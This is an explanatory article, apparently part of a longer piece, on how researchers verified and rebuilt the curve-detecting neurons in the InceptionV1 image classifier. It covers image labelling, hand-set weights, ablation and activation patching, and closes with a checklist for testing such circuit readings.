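| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | behaviour |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs and watched the response pass from one detector to the next | behaviour |
| Feature implementation | Worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the incoming weights | weights |
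| Feature use | Checked that later neurons use the detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature | weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Set new weights by hand and compared the resulting neurons with the originals | weights |

The behavioural arguments could all be right even if the explanation of the weights were wrong. A neuron that responds to curves might detect them by combining lines, corners or features nobody has named, and its responses to photographs of curves would be the same in each case.

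The three arguments from weights also differ in strength. Feature implementation is the reading itself, so it can't confirm the reading. Feature use provides a separate check, but it depends on labelling the later neurons correctly. Only the handwritten circuit involves running the proposed algorithm and comparing its results with those of the trained curve detectors.

Olah and colleagues regard the seven arguments as a general toolkit. They say all seven also work, with some changes, for high-low frequency detectors, but admit that several take a lot of effort for something like a dog head detector.

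### What photographs and drawings show about mixed3b 379

The group's most laborious work was on a single neuron, mixed3b 379, for which Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated it. The group had sampled a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units, so that rare strong responses appeared as often as common weak ones. Cammarata labelled an image as a curve if an arc oriented like the one in the neuron's optimized image spanned most of the image's width. An arc that was too flat, slightly turned or interrupted by an angle counted as an imperfect curve. The other labels were for images without a curve and for curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation.

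The labels separated cleanly by activation, but Cammarata had labeled many images that activated the neuron as having no curve. The group visualized which mixed3a neurons had caused these activations and found that many of the images contained faint curves he had missed. He had also begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. The group concluded that the neuron detects curves better than a human in these cases.

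That conclusion needs more support. The visualization shows whatever the contributing mixed3a neurons respond to, and many of those neurons are early curve detectors, so it could show a curve even if an early detector had fired by mistake. A better check would be to have a second person label the same images, again without seeing the activations.

Across ImageNet as a whole, most images labelled as curves actually produce a weak response or none, partly because weak responses are so common that even a few labelling errors among them outnumber the strong ones. The group therefore also weighted each image by its activation. Over a representative set of images, the share that comes from curves is

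$$\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{curves}} a(x)}{\sum_{x} a(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$. If a neuron fires 90 times at 50 and ten times at 450, the ten strong responses contribute half of the total.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The group considers this estimate conservative and attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The measure may well understate the importance of strong responses, since the max pooling after mixed3b passes on only the largest value in each window. Still, the 55% figure is much better evidence that the neuron mainly detects curves than that it detects only curves.

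Drawings allow more control. The group drew curves that varied in orientation and curvature, and some activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Those curves were similar in orientation and curvature to the optimized image, so two very different methods give similar results for what excites the neuron most. But a response that large is far outside the usual range for photographs, and it reveals little about how the neuron responds to an ordinary cluttered scene.

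A plot of activation against orientation and curvature has a triangular shape, because a tighter arc contains more directions and so matches detectors across a wider range of preferred angles. Drawn angles produced a stronger response when both sides were tangent to the preferred curve, and rounding the corner increased it further. This would be expected if the neuron adds up evidence for the tangent along an arc. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

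However, the plot has thin streaks where a barely visible change in the drawing shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The group calls the neurons fragile and found the same problem in the Gabor filters of conv2d1. An explanation in terms of lines and tangents doesn't predict these streaks. They could come from the many small weights that the reading leaves out, or from the network sampling the image on a coarse grid.

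Relying on drawings can also lead to the wrong label. In drawings, mixed4a 406 appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains all three responses. The group therefore thinks of it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

### A network with hand-set weights

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 30 January 2021) describes the rebuilt network and calls it an "artificial artificial neural network" because a person set its weights by hand instead of training it. The network has about 50,000 parameters and follows the same steps as the reading: Gabor filters, lines, early curves and curves, with positive weights along the tangent at each stage.

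The rebuilt curve detectors contain no values copied from InceptionV1. This matters because copied weights would reproduce the original's behaviour even if nobody understood them. Olah and colleagues call the result a "cleanroom reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without looking at its code. In a commercial cleanroom, one team studies the program and another rewrites it. The separation here was looser, because Olah, who made the first version, and Cammarata, who expanded it, had both studied the original neurons closely.

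Nobody has to make 50,000 separate decisions to set 50,000 weights. To see why, take ten early curve detectors feeding ten later ones through 5x5 grids, which requires 2,500 weights. One could generate all of them with a rule such as

$$W(u,v,i,o)=g_o(u,v)\,\cos(\phi_i-\phi_o)$$

where $\phi_i$ and $\phi_o$ are the orientations of the earlier and later detectors, and $g_o$ is a single arc-shaped grid of positive numbers rotated to the later detector's orientation. The cosine is 1 for matching orientations, 0 for a quarter turn and −1 for opposite ones. This rule is only an illustration, but it shows how rotational symmetry lets a short description produce a large number of weights.

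Based on the layer sizes in *Going deeper with convolutions*, the InceptionV1 layers that lead from the pixels to the ten curve detectors contain about 304,000 weights. The rebuilt network has roughly a sixth as many parameters. Some of the missing weights presumably serve other neurons in the same layers, such as colour detectors, and others may refine how the curve detectors respond.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of curve neurons by showing both the same drawn curves. The hand-built neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but they are less robust to changes in colour and texture. InceptionV1's shape detectors gradually take in signals from more sophisticated texture and colour neurons. The rebuilt network follows a reading made only of lines and curves, so it lacks those connections. Its weakness suggests that they help the original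 neurons handle changes in colour and texture.

Matching on drawn curves is a fairly easy test in that any good curve detector should respond most at one orientation and less as the curve turns away, whatever its internal workings. It would be more revealing if the hand-built neurons also shared features that the builder had no reason to include, such as a preference for comb-like lines or the same thin streaks of sensitivity. The match would then be much harder to explain as two different algorithms doing the same job.

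### Why running the network matters

The rebuilt network is especially useful because it avoids the main approximation in reading InceptionV1's weights. A drawing of the weights into mixed3b 379 leaves out 800 bottleneck ReLUs. In the rebuilt network, every response in the comparison has passed through the ReLUs.

Someone who rebuilt the boundary detector mixed3b 345 from its expanded weights would leave out conv2d2 89, because its routes cancel, and the new neuron would fail to respond to many boundaries. The mistake would be obvious as soon as the network ran. The curve neurons do work when rebuilt, which is good evidence that the tangent rule does not depend on ignoring the ReLUs.

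Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand does not show that the expanded weights of InceptionV1 are accurate. The rebuilt network has its own weights and gates, and the 800 bottleneck ReLUs in the original may switch on and off in a different pattern. Measuring the error these ReLUs cause still requires running the original network.

### Enough to detect curves, but perhaps not the same method

The experiment shows that an algorithm that builds curves from lines and early curves is enough for a network to respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1 does. It does not show that InceptionV1 relies only on this algorithm or would stop detecting curves without it.

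Two networks can even give the same output for every possible input while working differently inside. The larger of two non-negative numbers, $a$ and $b$, is both

$$a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

No test of behaviour can tell these apart. But setting the ReLU neuron's output to zero gives different results.

| $a$ | $b$ | Output of both networks | $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ with its ReLU neuron removed | $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ with its ReLU neuron removed |
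|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Training can find a solution that differs from the ones people design. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network that has to compute AND for every pair of its inputs with a limited number of neurons. Theorists had already designed solutions to this task, but training found one in which every neuron contributes to every output. It was more efficient than the designed solutions when the inputs were not very sparse.

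This objection is weaker against the curve circuit than against an algorithm devised from theory alone, because the group found the tangent pattern in InceptionV1's weights before building anything. The connections they used do exist in the network. It is still unclear how much the other connections contribute, including the many small ones. Gorton also found curve features in mixed3b beyond the ten neurons, and these would need their own explanation.

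### Changing the original network

Researchers have to change something inside InceptionV1 to find out which connections it relies on. Editing a weight alters a connection for every image. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average. In activation patching, researchers replace a neuron's activation with its activation on a different image and measure how the output changes.

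*Zoom In* calls circuits falsifiable and names weight edits as the test. If the reading of the curve detectors is right, removing the negative weights from early curves of the opposite orientation should make a detector in mixed3b begin to respond weakly to opposite curves, as in the no-inhibition column of the first table. The group also thought that editing the circuits could remove the combing, which spoils the detectors' use for tracing curves in photographs.

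All 96 neurons in the branch share the bottleneck's channels, so changing the weights from an early curve detector to those channels would affect the other 95 neurons as well as mixed3b 379. It is cleaner to recompute mixed3b 379 with the early detector's activation altered and leave every other neuron in mixed3b unchanged.

Patching can test how complete the reading is. Take two drawings that differ only in the orientation of a curve, 0° in one and 180° in the other. Run the network on the first drawing, but give the lines and early curves in mixed3a the activations they had on the second. If the reading is right, the 0° detector should switch off although the pixels haven't changed. The result is easier to judge as a share of the full difference:

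$$R=\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{0}}{z_{180}-z_{0}}$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_{180}$ are the detector's pre-activations on the two drawings. If they are 300 and −500, and patching the lines and early curves gives −340, then $R$ is 0.8. Patching all 256 neurons of mixed3a must give an $R$ of exactly 1, because mixed3b has no other input.

The reverse test should then patch every neuron in mixed3a except the lines and early curves. If this gives 180, $R$ is 0.15. For a neuron in the 1x1 branch, which has no bottleneck, the two shares would have to add up to 1. For mixed3b 379 they may not, and any difference from 1 comes from the bottleneck ReLUs. In this invented example they add up to 0.95, so the ReLUs would matter little. If both shares were close to 1, either group of inputs would be enough by itself. If both were close to 0, the detector would need both groups to change.

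Drawings that differ only in orientation don't test texture and colour neurons, so a high $R$ on those drawings would be weak evidence of how well the hand-built network performs on photographs, where it is weaker.

Ablation also requires choices, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six that define a test, including which parts to replace, what to replace them with, and whether to remove the circuit or everything outside it. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the replacement value alone can change which circuit researchers find for the same model and task. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori found that replacing parts of sparse language models with zero usually led to smaller circuits than replacing them with their average.

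Zero is a natural replacement for a curve detector's activation because the neuron is off most of the time. Using its average activation instead would leave it slightly on at every position, including on blank backgrounds, which never happens in normal use. But zero would be unusual for an earlier neuron that is nearly always on. A result is more trustworthy if it holds with both zero and the average.

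Where one measures the effect matters as much. The ten curve detectors might be important even if removing them hardly changed the network's accuracy, because later neurons could make up for the loss using double curves, boundaries or texture. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives this kind of self-repair as one reason ablation can understate a component's role, and notes that patching can overstate it. Measuring the pre-activation in the next layer captures the effect before later neurons can compensate.

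A drop in accuracy also needs a baseline. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks the channels of an image classifier by how strongly they relate to the tail of one Birman cat, then removes 70% of them. The probability of the correct class was 0.61 when the most tail-related channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when channels were removed at random. Removing that many channels does some damage whichever they are, so the useful comparison is between 0.61 and 0.83.

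Another test is to switch neurons on. *GAN Dissection* (2018) examines networks that generate pictures, and counts a group of neurons as causing an object only if forcing them off makes it disappear and forcing them on makes it appear. In one example, turning off certain neurons removed trees from a scene, and turning them on at chosen positions added trees. One could similarly activate curve detectors around a ring, using the right orientation at each position, and see whether the circle detectors in mixed4a respond even though the image contains no circle.

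Most published interventions on InceptionV1 have targeted later layers. Olah removed a head-with-neck detector and saw errors on animals facing right, and Rajaram and colleagues blocked connections between neurons selected for a concept. Bozoukov traced the circuit for animals facing left and right beyond mixed4c, to features in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and for dog legs. Bozoukov's experiment traces which features depend on each other, but it does not test a predicted pattern of weights, which the curve reading would make possible.

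A claim about weights has to be tested on the connections, and newer methods patch these individually. Žukowska and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, do this in vision transformers. They alter an image by cutting out the object and filling in the background. The connections in a proposed circuit then carry activations from the original image, while all the others carry activations from the altered one. If the model still recognizes the object, the circuit is sufficient within the trained network, which a rebuilt network cannot show. They point out that earlier methods for vision models identified important neurons without modelling the connections between them.

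### A checklist for a new reading

The order below puts cheap checks first, since a failure at an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. Check the copy of the model, including its normalization constants.
2. Find which branch each neuron is in, and list every ReLU, pooling step and normalization that the drawn weights skip.
3. Test the labels at both ends with photographs from the whole range of activations, as Gorton does by sampling from ten equal intervals. Add drawings if the feature is simple enough to draw.
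4. Write down what the reading predicts, including at least one thing that a rival explanation would not predict, before looking at any further results.
5. Predict the later neuron's pre-activation on new images from the weights in the diagram alone. A large error means that the missing inputs or the skipped ReLUs matter.
6. Patch the inputs that the reading names, then patch all the others, and compare both with the full change.
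7. Remove or edit the connections, using more than one replacement value and a random set of the same size for comparison. Measure the effect in the next layer before measuring classification accuracy.
8. Rebuild the circuit with its ReLUs, without copying weights, and compare it with the original on photographs as well as on the images that inspired the design.
9. Limit the claim to what passed. A working rebuild supports "this algorithm is enough", and "the network relies on this algorithm" also requires the interventions in steps 6 and 7.
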